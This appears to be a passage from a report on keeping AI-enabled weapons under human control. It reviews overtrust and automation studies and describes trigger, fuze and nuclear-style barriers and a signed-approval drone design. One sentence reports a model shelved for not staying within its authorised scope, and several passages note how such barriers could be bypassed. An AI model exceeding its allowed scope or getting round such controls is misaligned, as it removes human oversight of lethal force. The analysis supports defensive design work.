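The broadest evidence on whether people can take control back is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and colleagues. They combined 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation, in tasks such as air traffic control, fault-finding and the supervision of drones. The work had four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system counted as more automated if it did more of a given stage or helped with later ones.

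Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by score, then calculated how closely the two rankings matched. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if every increase in automation went with a higher score and −1 if every increase went with a lower one.

| Outcome as automation increases | Experiments | Average tau |
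|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload as people rate it | 12 | −0.24 |

More automation therefore tends to help until it fails, and then leaves people worse at doing the job by hand. The tau values measure how consistent these patterns are, not how much worse people become. The results for awareness also varied more than the average suggests. Five experiments found less awareness with more automation, four found no effect and two found more awareness.

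Onnasch and colleagues found a stronger correlation with performance after a breakdown, −0.90, in the six experiments where the automation moved from interpreting information to choosing an action. For the hypothetical drone, that would be a move from software that labels every tank on the screen to software that recommends which tank to attack. The operator's ability to take over may therefore start to decline as soon as the software proposes targets, before any move to veto mode.

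The evidence for the −0.90 figure is weaker than it looks. Judging by the individual results that Onnasch and colleagues list, only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from a team that included Onnasch and her co-author Dietrich Manzey. The direction of the result is plausible, since people who choose actions themselves have more reason to follow what is going on, but two experiments cannot establish where a weapon designer should set the limit on automation.

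Researchers also disagree about whether findings of this kind carry over to real control rooms. Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using them to predict performance in reasonably complex systems, because such systems behave in ways that nobody can deduce from simpler ones. Christopher Wickens, who worked on the meta-analysis, replied to another critic, David Kaber, in *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (2017). He argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can answer some of the doubts about its use in design. A warship under attack is closer to Jamieson and Skraaning's complex systems than to a laboratory task, but three of the 18 experiments used experts in realistic simulations, and the trade-off did not appear any weaker for them.

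How long people take to regain control matters as much as how well they do it. Most published measurements come from driving. In a simulator experiment published by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton in 2017, 26 drivers took between about 2 and 26 seconds to resume control after a prompt in non-emergency conditions. A ten-second veto period would be long enough for some of those drivers and far too short for others. People may also have stopped watching before the prompt comes. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes some studies that found drivers looked away from the road much more when automation was on, and others that did not.

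Unlike a driver, who can look up and see the road, someone supervising several drones may have been watching a different place when they have to take control of one. The Air Force laboratory tested an aid that pulled back from one drone's camera to a wide view and then moved in to the next drone's. The fully automatic version took about seven and a half seconds, which in a ten-second veto period would leave about two and a half seconds to look at the target, judge it and press "stop". Despite the delay, the aid helped participants decide where to point the second camera, and the results favoured letting them control the wide view themselves.

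van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams*, argue that giving a moral decision to someone who lacks time or information imposes an impossible task on that person. Their example is a self-driving car that abruptly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver then takes the blame for a fault in the design. They recommend making as many decisions as possible in advance and keeping live intervention for last-minute adjustments. This suits a convoy route that planners can study the day before better than a road where refugees may appear without warning.

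### Whether the person who approves an attack has judged it

Reserving a function for humans has limited value if the human simply repeats what the software suggests. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested whether people do this in a simulated drone mission. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as containing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to recall whether it had been marked as enemies or civilians. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children.

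The robot's opinions were random, and it disagreed with the participant half the time. In the first experiment, 135 people in a laboratory met the robot in person or on a screen. When it disagreed, they changed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and their decision on whether to kill went against their first judgment in 61.9%. In the second experiment, with 423 people online, the figures were 67.3% and 66.7%. When the robot disagreed, accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8% in the first experiment and from 65.0% to 41.3% in the second.

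In the second experiment, making the robot less humanlike barely reduced how often participants changed their minds. They changed 65.1% of their identifications when a plain machine disagreed through a text box, compared with 67.9% when a talking humanoid disagreed. They were more willing to abandon a judgment that the target was an enemy than one that it was a civilian, which is mildly reassuring.

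Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, and note that the robot had told participants it could make mistakes. But participants had little chance to discover how bad the robot was, because nobody told them which answers were right. If a person and a useful robot were each right 72% of the time, judging independently, they would disagree in about 40% of trials, or roughly five out of twelve. The random robot disagreed in six, so no participant could have told the two robots apart by how often they disagreed.

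When two equally good judges disagree about a yes-or-no question, each is as likely as the other to be right, so either could switch answers half the time without losing accuracy on average. Participants in the second experiment also believed that the robot was better at the task than they were, rating it 3.78 out of 5 and themselves 2.85. Changing their answers was reasonable given that belief, but their mistake was to form it without any evidence of the robot's accuracy. Designers could address this by showing operators how often the software has been wrong in similar conditions.

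In one respect, Holbrook's setup favored human judgment more than approval mode usually does, because participants committed to an answer before they heard from the robot. An operator in approval mode often sees the software's proposal first. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people deliberate before they receive advice might reduce overtrust. It might, but their participants had unlimited time to choose their first answer and still gave it up in most cases where the robot disagreed.

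Military training may make a difference. In an earlier survey experiment, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Respondents then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answers. They were more likely to change them if told the adviser had been extensively tested. People who knew a little about AI seemed most at risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy warrants.

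In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 respondents from the original survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person classified ten aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each, and the advice was right or wrong at random.

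The cadets changed their answers between half and two-thirds as often as the young members of the public. The paper's text gives rates of 6.5% for cadets and 11.6% for the public, while its summary tables give 14% and 23%. Cadets switched more often when the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of cases) than when testing was incomplete (4.6%). For the public, the level of testing made almost no difference (11.7% and 11.4%). Neither group treated the AI significantly differently from the human analyst.

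Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets judge more accurately than the public when to trust a machine. They suspect that the cadets' education is the reason, but say they cannot prove it. The practice rounds suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the public had more reason to take advice. Cadets identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52%, and guessing would have produced about 50%. The cadets were also surveyed in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

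These rates are lower than Holbrook's partly because they include cases in which the advice agreed with the respondent. Since the advice was random, about half of it would have disagreed, so doubling the higher set of figures gives rough rates of 28% of disagreements for cadets and 46% for the public. These are still below the 58% to 67% in Holbrook's experiments. One likely reason is that Kahn's respondents could compare most of the aircraft with a guide to wing and tail shapes, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory. An operator with an independent source to check may therefore be less likely to give in.

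People may be more willing to question a machine's moral advice than its identification of what is in an image. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly. Several wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, even when they agreed with its advice. This does not contradict Holbrook's result, because his participants had to decide what was in a picture, and many of them might have rejected a robot's view on whether killing was justified. Participants in the field study may also have overstated how independently they think. An attack requires both kinds of judgment, so an operator who would never let software decide whether to kill civilians may still accept its identification of the people on the screen as soldiers.

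None of these experiments tested a modern AI system. The advice labeled "AI" in the cadets' survey was random, as were the robot's opinions in Holbrook's study. Real software would be right much more often, which should save lives in most cases but could make its errors harder to catch. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, in a 2016 review cited by Kahn and colleagues, reported that people made significantly more errors of this kind with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. If that still holds, better target recognition will reduce the need for a human check in approval mode but also weaken that check.

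### What soldiers say they would accept

Enemark assumes that people will at some point be tempted to release a weapon from human control. Surveys could show when officers would find this acceptable, but according to Kahn and colleagues there has been little research on militaries. They cite surveys by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow in which military respondents trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI".

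The cadets' attitudes were similar. They agreed that AI has many beneficial uses by a margin of 88 percentage points, compared with 73 among the public. Yet they worried more about its dangers than the public did, and slightly more of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than people, whereas the public agreed by a margin of 27 points.

This caution is weak evidence against the idea that soldiers are eager to hand over control. But someone answering a questionnaire in a classroom is not under the pressure that would tempt them to do so. Patriot crews, for example, used automatic mode in 1991 despite official guidance against it. A more useful survey would describe a specific drone and ask officers whether they would choose veto mode if the link was failing, if the enemy had already done so, or if their own convoy was under fire. Even then, officers would be predicting their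 own behavior, and people are poor judges of how they will perform under pressure.

### The missing experiment

Enemark's second premise is that people change a setting more readily than an engineered feature. Testing it requires an experiment that varies only how hard it is to switch, and none of the experiments above did this. The Air Force laboratory varied who or what changed the level of automation, but never the number of steps or people needed to change it.

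Suppose that crews of two supervise six simulated drones guarding a convoy. Each session starts in approval mode, with occasional surges of enemy vehicles that arrive faster than the crew can approve attacks. Some civilian trucks look like military ones. The researchers assign each crew at random to one of three switches to veto mode:

- One step: either person presses a button.
- Two steps: the same person presses the button, then confirms a message explaining that the drones will fire unless someone stops them.
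- Two people: both must turn a control within a few seconds of each other.

Every crew can return to approval mode with one press. If returning were also harder for the two-person crews, they might stay in veto mode after a surge to avoid the effort, and the researchers could not tell whether the result came from the difficulty of leaving approval mode or of returning to it. A fourth group with no switch would show how many convoy vehicles are lost and how many civilian trucks are spared when only humans can perform the function.

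The researchers would record how often crews switch, how many seconds pass between the end of a surge and the return to approval mode, and what the crew believes about the mode. To measure beliefs, they could pause the simulation at random, blank the screens and ask each person separately, "What will drone 3 do if you do nothing for ten seconds?" This is better than asking for the name of the mode, because the pilots at Nagoya knew the name of their mode but misunderstood what it would do. Boardman and McNeish's *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle* lists the ability to predict a system's behaviour as one of six dimensions of human control.

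A few sessions should also include changes the crew did not order. For example, a command to move a drone closer to the convoy could put the drone in veto mode as a side effect. The time until somebody noticed would measure how silent the transfer was.

If Enemark's premise is right, the two-step and two-person groups should switch less often. The size of the drop matters more than whether there is one. If two-person crews switched a hundredth as often, a designer could treat the second control as a real barrier, but if they switched 80% as often, because the second person nearly always went along with the first, it would be little more than a formality. Crews might also expect the two-person procedure to be slow and learn to switch early, before a surge begins. The harder switch would then increase their time in veto mode.

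If 40% of one-step crews and 20% of two-person crews switched during a surge, the experiment would need about 80 crews in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Three groups of two-person crews would require 480 people, compared with 24 in the Air Force experiment on performance-based switching. Running several surges per crew would reduce the number needed and show whether crews that switch once without trouble become more willing to switch again.

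University students could take part in a first version, but the results would be more informative with serving crews, several days of sessions and a commander who sometimes presses the crews to work faster. No simulation can reproduce the fear of being killed. The US Army already tests Patriot crews against simulated friendly aircraft, so it has the staff and equipment to vary the switch and record how the crews use it.

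## Physical barriers between software and the weapon

Designers can build a weapon so that software cannot complete the firing path, the chain of parts that must all work before the weapon fires. If one part moves only when a person pushes it, the software can find targets and aim but cannot shoot. This goes further than a mode switch that needs two people or a confirming message, which still leaves the weapon able to fire by itself.

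A physical barrier must be independent of the component it restrains. If a drone's targeting program also checks whether the operator has pressed "fire", a bug or an update could disable that check. A switch in the wire that powers the detonator avoids this problem, as long as the program cannot close it. Designers also have reason not to rely on AI to restrain itself. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

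### The trigger on the Army's ATLAS system

ATLAS, an experimental US Army system for armoured vehicles, searches infrared video for possible targets and shows close-up images of them on a touchscreen. When the gunner taps an image, the turret swings the gun towards the object and the system recommends ammunition. The gunner can then approve the recommendation and pull the trigger, adjust the settings, or disengage, according to C4ISRNET's *How the Army plans to revolutionize tanks with artificial intelligence* (2020). Thompson's *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)* (2020) describes the aim as letting a crew engage three targets in the time normally needed for one.

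Most of the public evidence about the trigger comes from the Army's response to bad publicity. Defense One's *US Military Changing ‘Killing Machine’ Robo-tank Program After Controversy* (2019) reported that the Army began rewriting its request to industry to stress its policy on human control after the news site Quartz ran a headline in early 2019 about turning tanks into "AI-powered killing machines". Its engineers also described a physical safeguard. In Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019), project officer Bob Stephan said that a soldier has to press a palm switch to start firing, and otherwise "the firing pin will never get to the weapon". Three months later, Army sources confirmed plans for an automated turret using ATLAS. Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019) said that ATLAS would have no physical connection to the trigger mechanism.

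Stephan's claim is good evidence of what the engineers intended because it is specific and anyone with access to the vehicle could check it, even though the Army wanted to reassure people. It is weaker evidence about how the prototype that followed was wired. That prototype had a 50 mm gun in an uncrewed turret. A reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) sat about 20 yards from the turret and aimed the gun by tapping the screen. He could also have fired it if the Army had enabled one more button.

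Because the gunner was outside the turret, a signal had to carry the order to fire. The published accounts do not make clear whether the Army disabled the reporter's button by breaking a circuit or by changing a software setting. The fire-control computer chose the ammunition and set when the shells would burst, so it sent some instructions to the gun. If the firing signal passed through the same computer, a program could in principle generate it. The same doubt applies to the password-protected Super aEgis II. An inspector could test for this by disconnecting the gunner's switch, having the software send every command it can, and checking whether a firing current ever reaches the gun.

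Barth (2026), in *Armaments Center’s new automated fire control proves ability to defeat drones*, describes Army software that helps a remotely operated weapon station shoot down drones while its vehicle is moving. On a remote station, the gunner's hand has no mechanical link to the gun, so engineers must deliberately design any separation between software and trigger.

Even a fully mechanical trigger is not a permanent barrier because, as Breaking Defense pointed out, someone could fit a small AI-controlled motor to press it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns against autonomous weapons, told the site that the approval step "could easily be eliminated". That would be harder if the trigger signal did not run through a computer, because someone would have to install a motor in the turret, and the crew would probably notice it.

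The palm switch also protects human control only over firing, and no trigger can make crews look for targets themselves. ATLAS already detects and identifies objects, which the ICRC counts as part of selecting a target. Army engineers said that crews could add objects to the list, delete them or turn ATLAS off, and that the gunner should look through the sights before firing. Russell objected that people who are fully engaged in the decision should be looking for targets themselves.

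### Why a fuze needs two separate safety features

A fuze sets off the explosive in a shell, bomb or missile. It must not do so in a warehouse, on a lorry or beside the crew that has just fired the weapon. According to *Proving Fuze Safety* (2024), a presentation published by the US defence-industry association NDIA, fuzes of the First World War and earlier mostly relied on one safety mechanism, and their warheads tended to go off unintentionally. In the Second World War, fuzes began to require two independent conditions. The current US military rules are in *MIL-STD-1316 Revision F* (2017).

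The standard calls for at least two independent safety features, each able to keep the fuze from arming by accident. They must respond to different physical stimuli, and at least one must depend on something that happens after launch has begun. In a typical artillery shell, for example, the force of firing releases one lock and the spin from the grooved barrel releases another. A shell that falls off a lorry gets a jolt but does not spin, so the second lock stays in place.

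When features fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their individual chances. Suppose that each of two features fails in one munition in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both features fail in one munition in a million. Now suppose that a short circuit can disable both features at once, and does so in one munition in 10,000. The chance that both fail rises to about 0.000101, roughly a hundred times higher. A third feature exposed to the same short circuit would barely help, because the short circuit would still disable all three in one munition in 10,000. NDIA (2007) calls this a common cause failure, in which several components fail because of a single failure or a harsh environment.

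Fuze engineers therefore interpret independence strictly. Under guidelines published by the NDIA, the failure or subversion of one safety feature must not affect the others. Velocity and acceleration also do not count as different stimuli, probably because a computer can calculate velocity from acceleration, so one faulty sensor could corrupt both readings. According to the NDIA, if a fuze has no physical barrier in front of the explosive, its safety features must control at least three breaks in the energy supply, using at least two separate logic devices.

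NDIA's *Fuze Safety Design Quiz* describes a proposed design in which the munition's guidance processor reports to the fuze that it has measured a launch acceleration of 10 g for eight seconds. The quiz treats this as an invalid basis for arming, and the best-fitting reason among the offered answers is that the fuze does not sense the acceleration itself. If the processor is wrong, the fuze has no other evidence of a launch. A drone's warhead should likewise not rely on the targeting computer's report that the operator has approved an attack.

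Fuzes do not ensure that a person selects the target, though, because they respond to the same stimuli in every control mode. A drone takes off in the same way whether a person or a program will choose what it hits. Small drones may not carry a fuze of this kind. Many drop hand grenades, which an earlier edition of the standard, *MIL-STD-1316E*, excluded from its scope. To keep the attack under human control, arming would also have to require a human act. The warhead could have its own receiver, separate from the flight computer, and stay inert until a person sends it a signal. Software could still fly the drone into a tank by itself, but the explosive would not go off without that signal.

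### Always when authorised, never otherwise

American nuclear engineers developed barriers that depend on a human act because sensing a launch proved insufficient. Their basic requirement, according to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, is that a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never in any other circumstances. Insiders call this the "always/never rule". Either half would be fairly easy to meet alone. A bomb filled with concrete would never detonate, and a bomb with a single button would nearly always work. Meeting both is difficult because most safeguards against accidents also give the weapon another way to fail in a war.

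Crews kept essential parts of the earliest bombs separate. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) describes how they assembled the Hiroshima and Nagasaki weapons on the Pacific island of Tinian shortly before use. A green plug kept the circuits safe until the crew replaced it with a red one. From the late 1950s, designers sealed the nuclear material inside the weapon with its explosive. Sealed weapons needed less maintenance and suited forces that had to respond quickly, but they were always complete, so safety came to depend on switches.

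On 24 January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two bombs fell from it. One bomb's parachute opened, much as it would have in a deliberate attack. A Sandia engineer later noted that the accident had damaged or activated three of that bomb's four safety mechanisms, leaving one low-voltage switch to prevent a detonation. Donnell explains that dropping a bomb creates essentially the same physical conditions whether or not the drop is intentional. Engineers therefore added a signal of human intent that a fall could not imitate.

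The "unique signal" is a specific pattern that opens a strong link, a lock that blocks energy from reaching the parts needed for a detonation. Engineers at Sandia, a US weapons laboratory, designed the first strong links in the 1960s, according to Sandia Lab News (2013). Mueller, Spray and Cooper (1992), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, compare the signal to a route through a maze in which every junction offers two directions and nobody can turn back. One wrong turn locks the device in a safe state. If there were 20 junctions (an invented number), random pulses would get through about once in a million attempts, because 2²⁰ is just over a million.

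But accidents are not purely random. A damaged circuit may repeat the same pulse because of how its wires are laid out. Mueller and colleagues say that engineers usually cannot know these tendencies in advance, so they choose patterns that such tendencies make harder to produce by accident. Similarly, a program that makes a mistake once may make it every time the same conditions occur, so multiplying small probabilities can make an accident seem less likely than it is.

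The pattern must also stay out of the weapon until someone wants to use the weapon. Mueller and colleagues suggest keeping it on a separate object, such as a plug or card, that the operator inserts. They warn that badly designed software for correcting garbled messages might turn noise into the right pattern one step at a time. An AI component that filled in an approval because the operator probably meant to give it would defeat a human-only function in much the same way.

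This arrangement spares engineers from having to predict how the electronics in between will behave in a fire or crash. Only the device where a person enters the signal and the strong link must behave predictably. That is attractive for weapons with AI, since nobody can test a large learned program in every situation it may meet. If the program has no access to the approval signal, and a simple circuit blocks the detonator without it, designers can be confident in the circuit even when they are uncertain about the program.

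No barrier can survive an indefinitely hot fire, so engineers also add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that breaks irreversibly before the strong link can fail. Modern American weapons have two independent strong links, one that needs the human signal and one that responds to the weapon's expected path after launch. The two sets of links use very different designs so that one flaw does not defeat both, according to Citizendium's *Weak link-strong link*. Before the enabling signals arrive, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a million per accident, and no more than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions.

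Strong links do little against a person who has the weapon but no authority to use it. The unique signal's pattern is usually not secret, and Mueller and colleagues describe some of the protections where operators enter it as aimed at the "friendly fiddler" rather than a determined adversary. The permissive action link guards against the adversary with a coded lock that prevents arming or launch until someone enters the right code. Missile and submarine crews similarly need a code from outside before they can launch. A film by Sandia National Laboratories (2010) describes military resistance to these features, which is understandable given the "always" half of the rule, since a crew that never receives the code has a weapon that doesn't work.

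The two-person rule covers access to the weapon. At least two cleared people must be present, and each must know the task well enough to detect an incorrect or unauthorised action, which makes the rule stricter than a control that only needs two hands to operate.

### Leaving out the capability

The simplest way to stop software from selecting targets is to leave that capability off the weapon. A drone could be built without a program for recognising targets, or without a processor able to run one. The first atomic bombs followed a similar principle. They were kept without their nuclear material, so they needed no lock to prevent a nuclear explosion.

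Leaving the AI program out of a drone is cheap but easy to reverse. Someone could install it overnight, perhaps on every drone in a fleet, without changing anything a crew can see. Leaving out the processor that would run it is a better barrier because someone would have to open each drone and fit new hardware. An inspector can also look for a processor without reading any code.

However, last-mile guidance and navigation that compares the ground with stored pictures also need a processor. Designers might choose a chip that can track a shape but cannot recognise a tank. But the difference in computing power needed for those tasks may be small, and it could shrink as engineers write more efficient programs.

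Adding the missing part is also getting easier. The modules inside the Russian Molniya drones cost only a few hundred dollars. Breaking Defense reported that the parts of the ATLAS prototype could go on different vehicles or work with different weapons and sensors. Modular design saves money, but it means that a gun sold without automatic targeting may already have a socket for it. A designer who wants to keep automatic targeting off the gun should also leave out the socket, the spare power and the mounting space.

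Leaving out a part can also weaken human control. The pilotless Molniya apparently had no antenna, so no software setting could have restored an operator's link to it in flight.

### Nuclear methods on cheap drones

Nuclear weapons are few, costly and closely guarded, whereas armies buy small attack drones by the thousand and expect to lose them. A Ukrainian executive estimated that one missile costs as much as 10,000 small drones, which implies about $100 per drone if the missile costs $1 million. A separate approval circuit costing $20 (an invented figure) would add a negligible amount to the price of a nuclear weapon, but it would reduce the number of drones that $1 million buys from 10,000 to about 8,300. A commander could reasonably ask how many soldiers the other 1,700 drones might have saved.

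A drone does not need to meet the nuclear standard, because its failure might kill several people but would not destroy a city. But even rare failures add up over many flights. If an army flew a million sorties a year and the barrier failed on one in 10,000, about 100 drones a year could attack without a human act. Not all of them would, since the software would also have to command an attack.

Low-cost circuits are easier to test. Donnell explains that checking whether nuclear hardware survives an accident often destroys it, and that engineers cannot afford enough of these tests to prove safety. A drone maker could test 3,000 approval circuits to destruction. If every one held, the maker could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 would fail under the same conditions. The result would not cover conditions the tests left out, such as a clever enemy or an unusual software command.

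Nuclear custody is harder to copy for drones. The two-person rule works partly because guards and fences keep everyone else away from the weapon. A front-line unit may keep its drones in a van or a cellar, where one person with a soldering iron can work on them alone. Some nuclear weapons have a system that automatically damages critical parts if someone tries to reach them without permission. A drone maker could at least seal the approval circuit in resin, so that bypassing it would leave marks. But many drones explode on their first mission, which would destroy the marks.

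### A live human and a jammed link

If a barrier requires human approval during flight, the enemy can prevent the attack by jamming the signal. The barrier has still kept the weapon safe, because nobody dies without a human decision. For the commander, however, the weapon has failed to work when ordered, which breaks the "always" half of the nuclear rule and gives the enemy an easy defence. Militaries will therefore press hardest to remove the barrier where jamming is worst.

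Nuclear missiles avoid the problem because their crews supply the human signal before launch. This works when people have already chosen a fixed target, so it would also work for a drone sent to a particular bridge. It does not work for a drone that searches for tanks, because no one can judge a target before it is found. A signal at launch would show only that a human had launched the drone. Horowitz might accept that as sufficient human judgement, but it would not reserve target selection for humans.

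A separate arming circuit suits last-mile guidance better, because the pilot can send the arming signal when picking the target, before jamming cuts the link. However, the circuit cannot detect whether the tracking software later switches to another object, so digital authorisation has to tie the approval to one target.

Designers can also make the link harder to jam by using a fibre-optic cable or, as Enemark proposes, by having a nearby pilot control the drones, though that would put the pilot at risk. Both options still require a human to act during the attack, but they cost more than letting the software proceed on its own.

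### Whom a barrier restrains

Each of these barriers stops some people or components and leaves others free.

| Barrier | What it restrains | What it leaves free |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger wired separately from the computer | Targeting software | An operator who fires without looking |
| Fuze safety features | Accidents before and during launch | Any person or program that can launch the weapon |
| Unique signal and strong link | Fire, crashes and stray electrical signals | A person who has the pattern |
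| Permissive action link | Anyone without the code, including a captor | Whoever issues the code |
| Two-person rule | One person acting alone | Two people who agree |
| No suitable processor | Software updates and hurried crews | A workshop with spare parts |

A designer should therefore first decide which threat to guard against. A coded lock on a captured drone might stop the enemy from using it, but would not stop a targeting program that starts working after the crew has entered the code. A separately wired trigger prevents that program from firing the weapon, but a captor can still operate the trigger by hand.

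None of the barriers restrains the state that builds the weapon. A government can order a version without the approval circuit, or issue the codes to anyone it likes. Bruce Jette, the US Army's head of acquisition in 2019, described how the Army might one day use an automated turret that fires at five targets automatically after a person has approved all five. Breaking Defense noted that this would need the kind of automated trigger that ATLAS lacked. Such a turret would probably comply with Pentagon policy, and the defence secretary could waive the policy if it did not.

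The missing trigger would still have affected how the Army made the change. Someone would have had to request, pay for, test and install the part, leaving orders and invoices with names on them. A much smaller group could have changed a software setting in an afternoon. Requiring a physical part therefore makes a transfer of control harder to hide from auditors and legislators, if they have access to the records. Foreign governments usually do not, and would have to rely on other assurances, such as the promises some nuclear powers have made to keep AI out of launch decisions.

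## Software safeguards: permissions, lost-link defaults, displays, records and updates

A separate arming circuit can keep a warhead inert until a person sends a signal, but software has to specify which tank the person meant and how long the permission should last. If the drone is allowed to leave approval mode at all, software also has to enforce rules about who can make the change and when it ends.

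The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, is the American military's general safety standard. It ranks ways of dealing with a hazard from most to least effective, which gives a rough idea of how far to trust such measures. The most effective is choosing a design without the hazard, followed by changing the design to make an accident less likely or less severe, adding engineered devices, adding warnings, and relying on procedures and training. By this ranking, a drone that cannot fire without a person is better than one with a guarded switch, which is better than one with a warning on a screen. An order telling crews not to use veto mode ranks last. The ranking gives some official support to Enemark's preference for design, although it covers accidents in general.

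### A worked design

Suppose the hypothetical drone belongs to a unit with an operator, a commander in the same command post and a duty officer at a headquarters some distance away. The drone has manual, approval and veto modes. A small "release chip", separate from the computer that flies the drone and recognises targets, controls the arming circuit. The chip runs a short program from read-only memory and completes the circuit only when it has received the right permission. It accepts the changes in the table below. The roles and times are invented, and nobody has tested this combination.

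| Change | Who may request it | Who must approve it | Who receives notice | When it expires | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual to approval | Operator | Nobody else | Commander | End of the operator's shift | The drone stops proposing targets, circles for two minutes and flies home |
| Approval to veto | Operator or commander | Commander and duty officer, with separate keys | Operator, both approvers and nearby friendly units | After ten minutes, or on leaving an agreed area | Veto mode ends at once, and the drone circles and flies home |
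| Veto to approval | Operator, commander or duty officer | Nobody else | All three | End of the operator's shift | The change happens without a request |
| Any mode to manual | Operator, commander or duty officer | Nobody else | All three | Never | The drone circles and flies home |
| Handover to a new operator | Outgoing operator | Incoming operator, after stating what the drone will do if left alone | Commander | End of the new shift | The handover lapses, and the drone circles and flies home |
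| Any mode to unsupervised | Nobody | No approval is possible | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| New mode or new firing rule | Manufacturer | An independent test authority and the service that owns the drone | Every crew, before its next flight | When either approver withdraws consent | Impossible in flight |

One person can always move the drone towards human control, but two people in two places must approve veto mode. The duty officer is at a distance partly so that one approver is not under fire. Veto mode is harder to justify for a drone that hunts tanks than for a ship's gun, and a designer who agrees with Enemark would delete the veto row.

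The ten-minute limit returns the drone to approval mode even if everyone forgets about it. This matters because, in the US Air Force experiments on adaptive automation, the software raised the level of automation more often than it lowered it. But an expiry can surprise a crew that is counting on the drone to defend a convoy, so the console should warn them a minute beforehand. Renewing veto mode throughout an eight-hour shift would take 47 further pairs of signatures, and by the tenth pair the officers would probably be signing without thinking. A cap of two or three renewals would prevent this, but it would leave the crew in approval mode if the attack continues.

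### Approvals tied to a target, an area and a time

In approval mode, pressing "fire" creates a short message containing the drone's serial number, the tracking software's label for the tank, a still image of the tank, the area where the attack may happen and an expiry time 30 seconds ahead. The message also includes a number that the release chip will accept only once, so an enemy cannot record a genuine approval and replay it when the drone is over a different tank.

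The console then adds a digital signature, which it calculates from the message and a secret key stored on the operator's card. The release chip holds a matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot create them. If anyone changes a single digit of the message, the check fails. The targeting software has no access to the secret key, so it cannot produce an approval itself.

The chip can check the time against its own clock and the area against its own satellite receiver, although an enemy may be able to send the receiver false signals. Checking the target is harder, because recognising a tank takes a camera and the kind of large program the chip is meant to restrain. If the tracking software switches from the tank to a car beside it but keeps the label "target 14", the chip will still find a valid approval for target 14. A second, simpler tracker could compare the current view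 with the signed image and block the attack if they differ too much. It would catch some substitutions, but dust and smoke would also make it block attacks on the right target. The chip therefore enforces the approved target less reliably than the approved time or area, even though the target matters most.

### What the drone does when the link fails

The drone can detect a lost link only when messages stop arriving, so the console sends it a signed "link alive" message every second. In veto mode, the countdown to firing runs only while these messages keep arriving, because an operator whose "stop" command cannot get through is no longer supervising the drone. The messages show only that the radio works, so the operator could be asleep while they continue.

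Flying home, circling and self-deactivation all prevent the software from choosing a target, so the choice between them depends on practical risks. A drone that flies home can lead the enemy to its crew. Circling gives the link time to recover, but drains the battery and makes the drone easier to shoot down. Self-deactivation locks the warhead and brings the drone down, leaving explosives and electronics for whoever finds them. In the worked design, the drone circles briefly, then flies home with the warhead locked, and deactivates only if the battery will not last.

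A fourth default lets the drone continue, but only against a target that a person has already chosen. Last-mile guidance in Ukraine already works in a similar way, for instance on the Bumblebee drone described in Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. In the worked design, the drone may continue only if it holds an unexpired approval, is inside the agreed area and has tracked the target without a break. If the tank passes behind a barn and the software finds a tank on the other side, the drone must break off. It is probably the same tank, but the software would be making a new selection if it decided that.

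The expiry time limits how much can change on the ground after the operator's last look. With a 30-second expiry, the operator of a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour has to approve the attack within about 830 metres of the target. A commander who faces jamming over several kilometres will want a longer expiry, which would also give civilians more time to enter the target area.

### Displays that show what the drone will do

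The pilots at Nagoya knew the name of their mode but misunderstood its effect. A console should therefore describe the mode's effect, for example "will NOT fire unless you approve" or "WILL fire in 20 seconds unless you stop it". When the mode changes, the console should also sound an alert, show who ordered the change, and require the operator to acknowledge it.

The display also needs to show what the release chip reports, not the last command the crew sent. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a light on the control panel showed that a valve had received the signal to close. Operators took this to mean the valve was closed, but it was stuck open. A similar light on the drone's console could read "approval" because somebody had pressed the approval button, even though the drone was still in veto mode. If the chip's last report is more than a few seconds old,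 the console should show the mode as unknown.

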